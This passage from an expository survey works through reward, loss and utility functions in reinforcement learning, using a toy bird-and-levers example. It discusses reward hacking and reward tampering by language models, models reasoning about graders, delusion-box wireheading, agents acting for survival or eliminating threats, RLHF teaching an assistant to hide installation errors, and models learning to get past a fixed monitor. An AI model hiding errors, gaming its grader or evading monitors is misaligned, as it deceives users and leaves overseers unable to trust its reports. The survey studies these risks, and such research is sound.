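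*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) uses a similar construction to support a research programme in which a model learns a user's intentions from feedback and then supplies an agent's rewards. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves acceptably. Suppose the agent gets a reward every few steps if and only if its history is in H. Its best policies then produce acceptable behaviour if such behaviour is possible, so a suitable reward function exists. The paper acknowledges that a model might still be unable to represent this function or to learn it from a realistic amount of feedback.

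With rewards, the construction can fail if the interaction can end. Suppose the bird earns 1 for each action that matches its policy, which is to fly out of the window at the first step or, if it is still there afterwards, to use lever 1 for ever. Leaving at the first step earns a total of 1. Staying for the first step and then using lever 1 for ever earns 0 + γ + γ² + …, which is 9 when γ is 0.9. To prevent this, the reward has to stay at 0 for ever after the first action that deviates from the policy. The loss version doesn't have this problem, because no policy can get a total loss below 0.

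### Coherence and goals

Arguments about advanced AI sometimes start from the axioms of expected utility. An agent that violates them can end up with a strategy that is worse than another by its own standards. For example, suppose an agent will pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, a cherry for a banana, or an apple for a cherry. After three swaps, it has the fruit it started with and three fewer pennies. A highly capable agent would presumably correct any such mistake that we could notice, so we should expect it to look like an expected utility maximiser. Many people also think expected utility maximisers are dangerous.

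In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah objects that this does not constrain what the agent will do, because every policy maximises some utility function over histories. A robot that only twitches in a fixed pattern maximises a utility function that gives 1 for each twitch in the pattern. The fruit trader might prefer histories in which it trades in circles.

Shah also explains why von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't exclude such cases. Most of its axioms are about gambles. If we see only choices with known outcomes, the axioms require little more than transitivity, which we can satisfy by ranking the history the agent chose above the others. Shah leaves open whether people are likely to build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

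*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore the connection is to consider only simple losses. Over ten steps, a deterministic policy for the bird must choose a lever for each of about 12 million histories. Most such policies can't be described much more briefly than by listing all these choices, and the loss that fits one of them contains the same list, so it explains nothing. A loss of 0 for seeds and 1 for no seeds is far shorter and also predicts which levers the bird will come to prefer in a new cage. By this standard, the robot's twitching is no evidence of a goal, because the loss that fits it is no simpler than the pattern of twitches.

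Another restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on how it came about. The fruit trader ends up with the same fruit and less money, which can't be the best outcome if utility always rises with money. Without that condition, a utility function could give its highest value to the state in which the trader is three pennies poorer. The restriction therefore rules anything out only if we also assume something about which features of the world the agent cares about.

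Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, agrees that coherence permits any behaviour but argues that it still favours goal-directed behaviour. This is plausible for an agent that already cares about some outcomes, since it has a reason to give up habits that make those outcomes less likely. Training may have a similar effect, because developers usually reward AI systems for results, and a system that goes round in circles achieves fewer of them. Both arguments seem to merit weight, but they rely on facts about particular agents and their origins that do not follow from the axioms.

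### Reward as a training signal

A reward function can describe what an agent wants, but reinforcement learning also uses it to change the agent. De Font Reaulx notes, in 2026 slides on reward in natural agents, that we expect two different things of it. It should provide signals for learning, which in people means something simple enough to be innate, and it should be what the agent is trying to achieve, but one quantity need not do both.

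Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that trained agents will generally not pursue reward for its own sake. He calls an agent a *reward optimiser* if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, such as the reward for eating pizza without the pizza. A note from 2023 limits the argument to policy-gradient methods that do not use a model of the environment. In their simplest form, these methods let the agent act and then adjust the numbers θ that determine its policy:

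change in θ = α · r · ∇ log π(a | h)

Here ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction that makes the latest action more likely, α sets the size of the adjustments, and r is the reward that followed. The reward affects only how far θ moves and in which direction. If a trainer rewards the bird for using lever 1, the update strengthens whatever led the bird to that lever, whether it was a taste for seeds, a habit of going left or a desire for good marks.

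In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found a case where knowing the reward helps very little in predicting what training produces. They trained language models on mathematics with rewards that had little, no or even negative correlation with the right answer. Some of the models still became much better at mathematics, though the effect occurred only in certain models. The training probably brought out abilities these models already had, and it would be odd to conclude that they had learned to want wrong answers.

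According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern Branwen disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. An agent like AIXI, which predicts its future rewards and searches for the actions that maximise them, pursues reward by design. A system trained by policy gradients might also learn to plan this way if doing so gets it more reward.

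Language models learn to exploit flaws in their scoring. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four training games with loopholes, one of which allowed models to tamper with their reward. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that such behaviour is usually an unintended way of doing the task, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, and that this differs from seeking reward for its own sake. One commenter agrees that OpenAI's model o3 probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward if it could, but adds that what such models treat as "the task" is closer to the reward than to what people intended, which could make them unsafe for similar reasons.

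Models' written reasoning provides more direct evidence. According to a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, several frontier models have reasoned during training about what the grader will reward, without special prompting. This suggests that they seek reward, but it is a poor measure of how much, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. A model might also seek the grader's approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* examines o3's reasoning about reward and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

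Other aims would fit the same behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes agents that care about the reward for a single action but typically behave just like agents that care about the reward for a whole episode. *Physics of RL* mentions a model that has memorised a good action for every training environment. The policy-fitting loss would be a fair description of such a model.

An observer can tell some of these possibilities apart by changing what the model believes. A model pursuing the grader's judgement and a model pursuing the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) therefore trains models on synthetic documents that give them different beliefs about what the grader rewards. Similarly, if the bird were convinced that the trainer now gives good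 marks for lever 3, it would stay on lever 1 if it wanted seeds and move if it wanted good marks.

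## Preferring observations and preferring states of the world

A reader of *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* objected that a loss over histories probably doesn't describe most people, who "don't stop caring about their children when blindfolded". A blindfold changes what a parent sees, but not what is happening to the children. If the parent's loss depended only on the latest observation, it would be the same in darkness whether the children were asleep or had fallen into a pond. It would also be the same whether the parent saw happy children or a film that looked exactly like them.

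### A picture of seeds

The hungry bird has the same problem, although it doesn't show with the three levers. With those levers, the bird sees seeds exactly when the feeder releases them, so a loss for not seeing seeds is also a loss for the feeder not releasing any. Suppose we add a lever that always shows a picture of seeds on a screen, and the bird can't tell the picture from real seeds.

| Lever | Chance of seeing "seeds" | Chance of real seeds | Expected loss over observations | Expected loss over real seeds |
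|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Picture | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a loss over observations, the bird should choose the picture, even if it starves in front of the screen. Choosing the picture gives a total loss of 0 for every γ, while a bird that stays on lever 1 has a regret of 0.1.

Changing the loss values would not help. If "seeds" has a lower loss than "no seeds", the lever that shows the picture is best, and if it has a higher loss, lever 3 is best. A loss ℓ(a, o) can rule out the picture by penalising the lever that shows it, but the designer then has to know which lever works the screen. If the screen were wired to lever 1 instead, the same loss would lead the bird to choose the wrong lever.

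The difficulty arises when different states of the world produce the same observation. Let O(s) be the observation that state s produces. If O(s) = O(s′), then ℓ(O(s)) = ℓ(O(s′)), even if s is much better than s′.

A loss over whole histories can score the same observation differently depending on what came before it. A blindfolded parent who has just put the children to bed has a different history from one who has just heard a splash, so the loss can differ even though both see only darkness. However, no loss over histories can distinguish two worlds that have produced exactly the same history, even if the children are safe in only one. People do seem to care about such differences. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, which develops rewards for things an agent doesn't perceive, gives the example of a woman in Dominica who donates money to save someone in Africa from malaria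 and may never see the result.

### Turner's argument

Before he came to see reward as a training signal, Alex Turner used this many-to-one problem to argue against basing an agent's reward on what it sees. In his thought experiment, a wise and moral person studies each image from the agent's camera for as long as they like, and the score they give it is the agent's reward. Even this person could not grade a black image without knowing what else was happening, or tell whether an image of people dying was real or a perfect fake. Scoring complete histories of the universe avoids this problem, because a function could give 1 to every history that leads to a better world than today's and 0 to all the others.

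If a designer stops grading images and looks instead for any rewards that produce good behaviour, nobody can judge those rewards without knowing the environment. Suppose the agent's reward is the number of blue pixels it sees. It might look at blue objects, or find a way to show itself a plain blue image for ever. This reward could work well for a robot meant to gather blue blocks, but stop working if the robot got a paintbrush and could paint other things blue. Turner concluded that alignment is a property of a reward function in a particular environment, which makes the designer's job much harder.

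His argument applies to a farsighted agent that can work out the best policy, sees only part of its environment, and gets a Markov reward for its current observation. He thought it also held for rewards based on the last n observations, unless n was enormous.

Farsightedness matters because shortcuts can take time to reach, and a more farsighted bird will go hungry for longer to reach one. Suppose the screen showing a picture of food is k steps away and the bird finds nothing to eat on the way. Its total loss is 1 − γᵏ if it goes to the screen and 0.1 if it stays on lever 1, so it should go if γᵏ is above 0.9. With γ = 0.95 it should walk up to 2 steps to the screen, with γ = 0.99 up to 10, and with γ = 0.999 up to 105.

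Turner also listed exceptions. If the agent can see the whole state of a finite, deterministic environment, some Markov reward makes only desirable behaviour optimal. Very detailed observations probably ease the problem. The argument does not apply to methods that grade whole sequences of behaviour, or that train the agent on something other than a reward for each observation.

He no longer endorses the post, because it treats a reward function as specifying the agent's goal. His retraction concerns trained systems, so it doesn't affect the calculation for the bird, which is about the policy that minimises a given loss. Even so, some trained systems behave differently depending on how they expect to be scored. Apollo Research found that one model, late in its training, broke an explicit promise in 9 per cent of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and far more often when it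 believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. Earlier in training, the rates were 24 and 40 per cent respectively.

### The delusion box

The picture lever offers the bird one false observation. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau considered what an agent would do if it could make itself see anything. They placed a *delusion box* between the agent and the rest of the world, which they called the inner environment. At each step, the agent acts on the inner environment and chooses a program d for the box. If the inner environment produces the observation o, the agent receives d(o). The box initially passes every observation through unchanged.

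Ring and Orseau compared four agents similar to AIXI, each with a different utility function. They assumed that the agents had explored enough to be fairly sure that a box existed. They presented most of their results as statements with supporting arguments rather than as rigorous theorems.

Their *reinforcement-learning agent* receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, so it programs the box to show a reward of 1. Let p be the probability it gives to having a box, and r̄ its average reward if it has a box but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

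p > 1/(2 − r̄)

A bird that gets 0.9 per step from lever 1 would use it once p passed 0.91.

The *goal-seeking agent* gets a utility of 1 when its observations first meet some goal, and every step of delay halves the value. Suppose the box can display the required observations in 3 steps, while the real work takes 10. Using the box is worth at least p × 2⁻³ and doing the work is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent uses the box if p is above 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8 per cent.

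The *prediction-seeking agent* gets 1 for each observation it predicts correctly. The world is hard to predict, so this agent makes the box show it completely regular observations. Like the goal-seeking agent, it has to stop observing the world to do this, whereas the reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite only its reward and keep observing everything else.

Only the *knowledge-seeking agent* doesn't use the box all the time, because it learns nothing about the world from the output of its own program. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent may be the most suitable for artificial general intelligence. Its utility also depends only on its history, so scoring histories need not lead to self-deception. An agent has a reason to deceive itself when it can fake high-scoring observations, but it can't fake a discovery. The drawback is that people mostly want agents to do things other than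 make discoveries.

An agent that uses its box can still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau then let the environment read and change the agent's program. A reinforcement-learning agent with a box gets full reward for as long as its program stays intact, and in the simple case they analyse, it acts exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice, because it can't watch for threats while the box replaces its observations of the world. It might first make itself safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating the threats before using the box.

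An agent may therefore need to know a lot about the world even if it cares only about what it sees. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that agents good at a wide enough range of goals have the information to reconstruct their environment, even if they see only part of it. The goals in that proof are about the environment's real states, and the paper leaves open whether the same holds for goals about observations.

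One answer to the delusion box is to base utility on the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* concedes that this requires an accurate model, but points out that an agent with a bad model can fail in simpler ways, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

### When a person gives the score

If a person supplies the score, the agent can do well by misleading that person. This can happen in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots with rewards learned from people's comparisons. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a case where the system sees the whole state of the world but the person sees only part of it.

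Let G(s) be the true total reward of a sequence of states s. The person sees only the observations o, and then gives each possible sequence a probability B(s | o). The person's estimate of the total is

G_obs(o) = Σ B(s | o) G(s)

Lang and colleagues prove that if a given state always produces the same observation and the program has unlimited comparisons to learn from, RLHF favours the policies with the highest expected G_obs. These are the policies whose results look best to the person.

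In one of their examples, an assistant has installed the drivers for a graphics card and can either stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running calculations on the card. If it tries, it can log any errors or hide them. The user sees only the log, which is the same after a hidden failure as after stopping. Suppose the total rewards are 1 for stopping, 11 for a successful installation, −4 for a logged failure and −5 for a hidden one.

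Suppose the installation works half the time, and a user who sees nothing in the log about CUDA thinks there is an even chance of a hidden failure. Silence then looks worth ½ × (−5) + ½ × 1 = −2, so hiding errors looks worth ½ × 11 + ½ × (−2) = 4.5. The table compares this trusting user with a suspicious one, who thinks a silent log has a 0.9 chance of hiding a failure. For the suspicious user, the installation works only one time in ten.

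| Assistant's choice | True value, trusting user | Apparent value, trusting user | True value, suspicious user | Apparent value, suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Install and log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.86 |

RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors from the trusting user. With the suspicious user, the assistant should stop, but it learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because stopping looks like a cover-up to that user.

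Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation*. Compared with the best policy, the learned policy makes the person overestimate its results by more on average, so it looks better. In the second failure, *overjustification*, the learned policy makes the person underestimate its results by less than the best policy does, but has a lower true value. They compare overjustification to a student spending a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

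"When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both occur whenever RLHF prefers a suboptimal policy to an optimal one. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate. The preferred policy has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the optimal policy, so this difference is larger for the preferred policy. It must therefore have a larger average overestimate (deceptive inflation), a smaller average underestimate (overjustification), or both.

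The proof does not restrict what the person believes, but the problem disappears if the person knows the assistant's exact policy and reasons perfectly. A user who knew that the assistant always tried to install CUDA and hid its errors would conclude from a lack of output that the installation had failed. People rarely know this much about the system they are judging.

### Correcting for what the person believes

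A training program that knew the user's beliefs could try to allow for them, but this works only in some cases. A successful installation of CUDA leaves the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so the program can infer only an average of the two totals from the user's choices. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, totals of 21 for success with errors hidden and 1 for success with errors logged would lead to the same choices as the true totals of 11 and 11. A program that settled on 21 and 1 would still teach the assistant to hide errors.

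Lang and colleagues call what the feedback leaves open, apart from a constant, the *ambiguity*. It consists of every change to the totals that some reward function could produce and whose expected value under the user's beliefs is zero, whatever the user observes. In a second example, about installing a Python package, there is no ambiguity. When there is none, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred totals. In four test cases where standard RLHF failed to find the best policy, a version that knew the simulated user's beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck.

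Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that people judge a few high-level features, such as whether a robot has grasped a ball, since people don't really assign probabilities to whole sequences of states. In an experiment from 2017, people watching a video sometimes approved of a simulated robot hand that was only in front of the ball, because the hand seemed to be holding it. If the training program were given their beliefs, it could treat their approval as approval of grasping. The ambiguity about a person's preferences disappears if their beliefs about different observations are varied enough to cover every combination of features that the environment allows. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate people's beliefs, but their work is theoretical so far.

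*RLHS* (2025) argues that people's uncertainty about the future causes the same problem as their partial view of the present, and proposes collecting feedback in hindsight, once the consequences are clearer. Experiments in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) suggest that the problem is real. In them, RLHF raised the share of explicitly positive claims from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent in scenarios where the truth was unknown, and from 11.8 to 67.9 per cent where the truth was negative.

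An assistant may also have good reasons to limit what a person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistants that share the person's goals completely. Such an assistant may still need to take an action that gives the person less information than an otherwise equivalent one, because its choice of action can signal something that only the assistant knows. It may also hide some details to learn what the person wants from the choices they make without those details. This reason disappears if the person can tell the assistant what they want. Finally, the assistant may hide information because people may make more mistakes when they have more of it. Hiding something from a person therefore doesn't show that an assistant has the wrong goals.

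### Making the score harder to fake

One reply to all these examples is to give the agent, or the person scoring it, more information. If the bird can feel hunger and its loss depends on that feeling, the picture of seeds doesn't help it. But a lever that released an appetite suppressant would, and a delusion box could fake any sensation. More detailed observations remove some shortcuts, but they guarantee a correct score only if every difference that matters in the world changes what the agent observes.

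Another reply is to score the whole history of observations. Suppose the bird finds an unfamiliar lever that either always gives real seeds or always gives a picture, and the two are equally likely. One step later, the bird feels full with probability 0.9 if it has eaten and 0.1 if it has not. The probability that the lever gives real seeds rises to 0.9 if the bird feels full and falls to 0.1 if it feels hungry. The next time the bird sees "seeds" from this lever, its expected loss over real seeds is therefore 0.1 if it felt full and 0.9 if it felt hungry.

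A score for the latest observation alone can't make this distinction. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) makes the same point about rewards learned from people's comparisons, and recommends scoring the beliefs an agent would form from its history. These beliefs depend on a model of the environment, which the agent usually has to learn. More comparisons reduce the error from limited feedback, but not the error from a faulty model.

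A person or program that scores an agent's history checks how the agent got its result. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer questions and gave them access to a forbidden source of correct answers. When only the final answers counted, the models learned to use the forbidden source almost every time. With a fixed monitor that read the full record, the rate was still between 25 and 97 per cent. It fell to about zero when the monitor kept learning during training and a separate program checked its accusations. Reading the full record was not enough on its own, because the models could learn to get past a fixed monitor.

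A designer can also try to make shortcuts unavailable. If the hungry bird's cage has no screen, a loss over observations works well. But the designer must think of every shortcut the agent might find, which gets harder as agents become more capable.

If a trainer can't remove a shortcut, they may be able to penalise its use. Distance alone won't deter a patient bird, but a penalty at every step can. Suppose that at each step the bird spends at the screen, the trainer catches it with probability q and gives it a loss of 1 instead of 0. The screen then has an expected loss of q per step, so the bird prefers lever 1 if q is above 0.1. The trainer doesn't have to watch all the time, but the bird must not be able to tell when the trainer is watching.

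## Losses defined on what the agent does not observe

A designer who wants the bird to eat real seeds can also define the loss on the seeds themselves. This avoids a practical difficulty with scoring observations too. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022) points out that the designers of a paperclip-making agent would have to know what a world full of paperclips looks like to score what the agent observes. Even with a loss on the world, the bird still knows only its history, so the loss can guide it only through its beliefs about the world.

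### From worlds to histories

In *Utility versus reward function partial equivalence*, Stuart Armstrong compares utility functions, which score possible worlds, with reward functions, which score histories. A world here includes everything that happens in it, so it contains the agent's history.

Rewards are easy to convert into utilities. If the interaction lasts n steps, the utility of a world is the sum of the rewards along the history in it. If the interaction never ends, the utility can be the discounted sum of the rewards, provided that they are bounded.

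To go the other way, choose any default policy π′. Let V(h) be the expected utility of the world, given the history h, if the agent follows π′ from then on. The reward for each step is the resulting change in V:

rₜ = V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)

Over n steps, these changes add up to V(hₙ) − V(h₀). The agent has no actions left after the last step, so V(hₙ) is the expected utility given everything it has observed, whatever the default policy π′ is. V(h₀) is the same whichever policy the agent follows. An agent that maximises its expected total reward therefore also maximises its expected utility, however bad π′ is.

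Suppose a lever always produces the sight of seeds. The bird assigns probability q to this being only a picture, and it can never find out from its observations. The lever's expected real loss is q per step, compared with 0.1 for lever 1, so the bird should prefer lever 1 if q is above 0.1. Two birds that care equally about real seeds, one with q = 0.05 and the other with q = 0.3, have different converted losses for the same history, because the converted loss depends on the bird's beliefs as well as its preferences.

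A reply under Armstrong's post distinguishes maximising the expected value of U from maximising one's future belief about U. Only an agent with the second aim would gain by editing its memory to deceive itself. A bird with the first aim judges the plan by its present beliefs, and so expects the edit to produce no seeds.

Another comment describes two worlds. People are happier in the second, but the only way to get there from the first is to kill everyone and replace them. Someone who objects to this replacement needs a utility function that depends on how a world came about as well as on its final state.

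### Endless interactions

If the interaction never ends, Armstrong divides each change in V by the discount weight of its step, so that discounting restores the original change:

rₜ = (V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)) / γᵗ

Because there is no longer a last step at which the default policy stops mattering, Armstrong requires that U *asymptotically ignores the future*. This means that the difference in expected utility between following any two policies after step t shrinks to zero as t grows.

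Even then, a bounded utility can require unbounded rewards. Suppose an agent gains utility 1/t² each time it takes action a at step t, counting from 1, and the default policy never takes a. The total utility is at most about 1.64, but the reward for taking a at step t is proportional to 1/(t²γᵗ). For γ = 0.9, that expression is about 1.1 at step 1 and 35,000 at step 200.

Armstrong's counterexample shows what can go wrong without the condition. An agent has two actions, a and b. Its utility is 1 if it always chooses a and 0 if it ever chooses b. If the default policy always chooses b, then V is 0 after every history, so every reward is 0 and the agent has no reason to choose a.

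Armstrong concludes that some bounded utility functions have no corresponding reward function, but the example shows only that the construction fails for one choice of π′. If the default policy always chooses a instead, V drops from 1 to 0 at the first b. The reward for that step is −1/γᵗ, which discounting turns into a penalty of 1 no matter when the first b occurs. Even a Markov reward of 1 for a and 0 for b produces the right behaviour, because it makes "always a" the best policy.

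The equivalences also require the agent to calculate these expected values exactly, which no real agent can do. Armstrong suggests that in practice utilities are more useful if we know which outcomes we want, and rewards are more useful if we know which moves are good. The conversion also assumes a fixed set of worlds. New evidence can change their probabilities, but if the agent comes to believe in a world outside the set, U gives it no score.

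### Scoring the agent's model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, starts with an everyday example. He cannot see his dogs, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He bases this judgement on his mental model of the house rather than on what he currently sees or hears. Watching a film changes his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the dogs.

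His agents likewise compute utility in two steps. First, the agent finds the model m that best explains its history, taking into account how plausible each model was at the start. Then it averages over the sequences of hidden states z that the model allows:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, m) u_m(h, z)

This is again a conditional expectation, but it uses only the most probable model. For example, if the bird with q = 0.3 has one model in which the lever gives seeds and another in which it shows a picture, it adopts the first and expects no loss from the lever. Armstrong's conversion keeps both models, so the lever has an expected loss of 0.3 and the bird chooses lever 1.

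Hibbard tests the idea on two small environments in which the agent can override its own observations, as with a delusion box. In one of them, the agent observes a variable that takes a random value, keeps it for four steps and then takes another. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts the next value correctly. If it keeps observing the variable, it is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the remaining one, an average of 0.875. If it permanently overrides its observations, it can no longer see the variable and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to override them.

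These agents want accurate observations because they need them to predict well. Hibbard notes that an agent in a deterministic environment would no longer need to observe once it had learned an accurate model. The bird is protected from self-delusion more directly, since a good model of the picture lever contains no seeds. He offers his two examples as a demonstration and does not prove that any broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

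The main drawback is that the designer must write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes writing a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and having the agent search its model for matches to "John Smith" and "healthy". The specification could include photographs, sounds or a written description. If nothing matches, the agent either fails or keeps exploring. If the specification is too loose, it could match the wrong thing. For example, a bird looking for whatever resembles a photograph of seeds might choose the photograph itself.

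The agent repeats this matching as its model improves. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the utility has to be a function of the entire history because the model is also a function of the entire history.

### When the model changes

An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states that its model contains. Changing it can leave a goal undefined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this problem an *ontological crisis* and gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no atoms in the old sense.

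Losses over observations avoid this problem, because the sight of seeds is the same observation whatever the bird thinks seeds are made of. De Blanc recognises this advantage but rejects the solution because observations are only a proxy for the changes designers want in the world.

He proposes translating the new model into the old one. Let φ map each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of these old states, weighted by their probabilities. A program searches for φ together with a map in the opposite direction, adjusting both until each model approximates the other. If we translate a new state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get roughly what the new model predicts. The observations should also agree. The program measures the mismatch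 by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. This table shows the translation from the best of ten runs of the program, and what the same translation would do to a different goal.

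| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second cell from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent still goes to the right-hand end, as expected. But this is an easy case, because the agent can see when it is there. With the other goal, the middle cell becomes half as good as the second one, and it is unclear whether the original goal justifies that. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It applies only to models that have finitely many states and share the same actions and observations, and it takes too much computation for large models.

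### Uncertainty about the loss itself

In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that don't know which utility function is the right one. As Hibbard describes them, they have a pool of possible utility functions and use the behaviour they observe to decide how much weight to give each. In terms of losses, such an agent minimises

Σ P(h) Σ P(Lᵢ | h) Lᵢ(h)

where the outer sum is over complete histories and the inner one is over the candidate total losses Lᵢ.

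Suppose, for example, that a trainer wants either the bird or its chicks to eat, and the bird has to work out which. Lever 1 feeds the bird with probability 0.9 and never feeds the chicks. A nest lever always feeds the chicks and never the bird. If p is the probability that the trainer cares about the chicks, the expected loss is 0.1(1 − p) + p on lever 1 and 1 − p on the nest lever. The bird should choose the nest lever if p is above about 0.47. Seeing the trainer carry worms to the nest would raise p.

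The answer depends on the relative scale of the two candidate losses. Doubling the loss for hungry chicks would not change the choice of a bird that was certain of either candidate, but it would lower the threshold for p to about 0.31. Observing which loss the trainer has does not determine the relative scale.

Dewey's candidate utility functions score histories, so they remain defined when the agent's model changes. However, a new model may change how the agent interprets the evidence, and the pool of candidates must include a suitable one from the start. If the trainer wants real seeds, a suitable loss over histories must again include beliefs about which histories contain real seeds.

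### Rewards that an experiment could estimate

Conditional expectation turns any utility into a score for histories. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* argues that unobserved rewards still need separate treatment, because this conversion preserves expected utility but not regret.

The bird with q = 0.3 stays on lever 1 and has an expected loss of 0.1. A bird that knew whether the other lever's seeds were real would use that lever only when they were, for an average loss of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.03. The first bird's regret is therefore 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.07. After the conversion, the other lever has a loss of 0.3 in both worlds, because it looks the same in both. Lever 1 is then best in both worlds, so the regret is 0 and no longer includes the loss that comes from not knowing whether the seeds are real.

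No learning method could remove this regret if nothing ever distinguishes the picture from real seeds. Kosoy therefore restricts rewards to differences that some experiment could detect. She defines an *instrumental state* by how the world would respond to everything the agent might do from now on, which makes it the same kind of object as the environment μ. Two states count as one if the world would respond identically to every policy from either of them.

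An *instrumental reward function* R assigns a number to each such state. It must be continuous, so that differences that show up only in the very distant future have little effect. It must also be *affine*, which means that for any two states μ and μ′,

R(pμ + (1 − p)μ′) = pR(μ) + (1 − p)R(μ′)

No experiment can distinguish a mixture of two states from a gamble between them, so the value of the mixture should equal the expected value of the gamble.

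Kosoy also gives a definition in terms of experiments. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually and a bounded score for the history it produces. The reward for a state is the expected score if the experiment starts there. She proves that the two definitions are equivalent. For every continuous affine R with values between 0 and 1, there is an experiment, with scores between −2 and 2, whose expected score is exactly R.

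The agent does not have to carry out the experiment to get the reward. For the chicks, the experiment might be to fly to the nest and see whether they have eaten. The chicks count as fed even if the bird stays at the levers. Kosoy's own example is an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to look in, but opening it sends the machinery out of control and ruins the paperclips. The agent has to check often enough to learn which levers work and otherwise keep the shutter closed.

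She then derives a regret bound for agents that see which state they are in but don't know what it is worth. For instance, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight, and can tell them apart by colour, but doesn't know which metal is heavier. It can weigh a ball to find out. The agent in the proof alternates between acting on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs and running experiments to estimate the reward. As γ approaches 1, its regret is at most a constant times

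∛[(τ + t)(D₁ + 1)(D₂ + 1)(1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ))]

Here t is the longest expected duration of an experiment, D₁ and D₂ measure how complicated the possible reward functions are, and τ measures how much the starting state can matter in the long run. The theorem requires τ to be finite, which excludes traps.

The corresponding bound for rewards that the agent perceives has a square root instead of a cube root. As γ rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, the cube root falls from 0.36 to 0.10 and the square root from 0.21 to 0.03, leaving out the other factors. A rough calculation explains the difference. If an agent spends a fraction ε of T steps on experiments, it loses about ε per step and is left with an error of about 1/√(εT). These are equal when ε is 1/∛T.

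Instrumental rewards don't depend on the agent's model, because every model predicts how the world would respond to the agent's actions. The remaining difficulty is specifying one. A designer who starts with a reward for the states of one familiar model has to extend it to all possible states, and there are usually many ways to extend it. Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's translation would produce an affine function.

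Death is also a problem if the agent receives the same special observation forever afterwards, because death is then a single instrumental state with a fixed reward. A parent bird could not prefer dying to save its chicks over dying for nothing. Kosoy considers allowing many states after death, but the agent could not learn their rewards by experiment. She suggests it could rely on an adviser instead, as people who sacrifice themselves may rely on the values of their society.

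### Scoring computations

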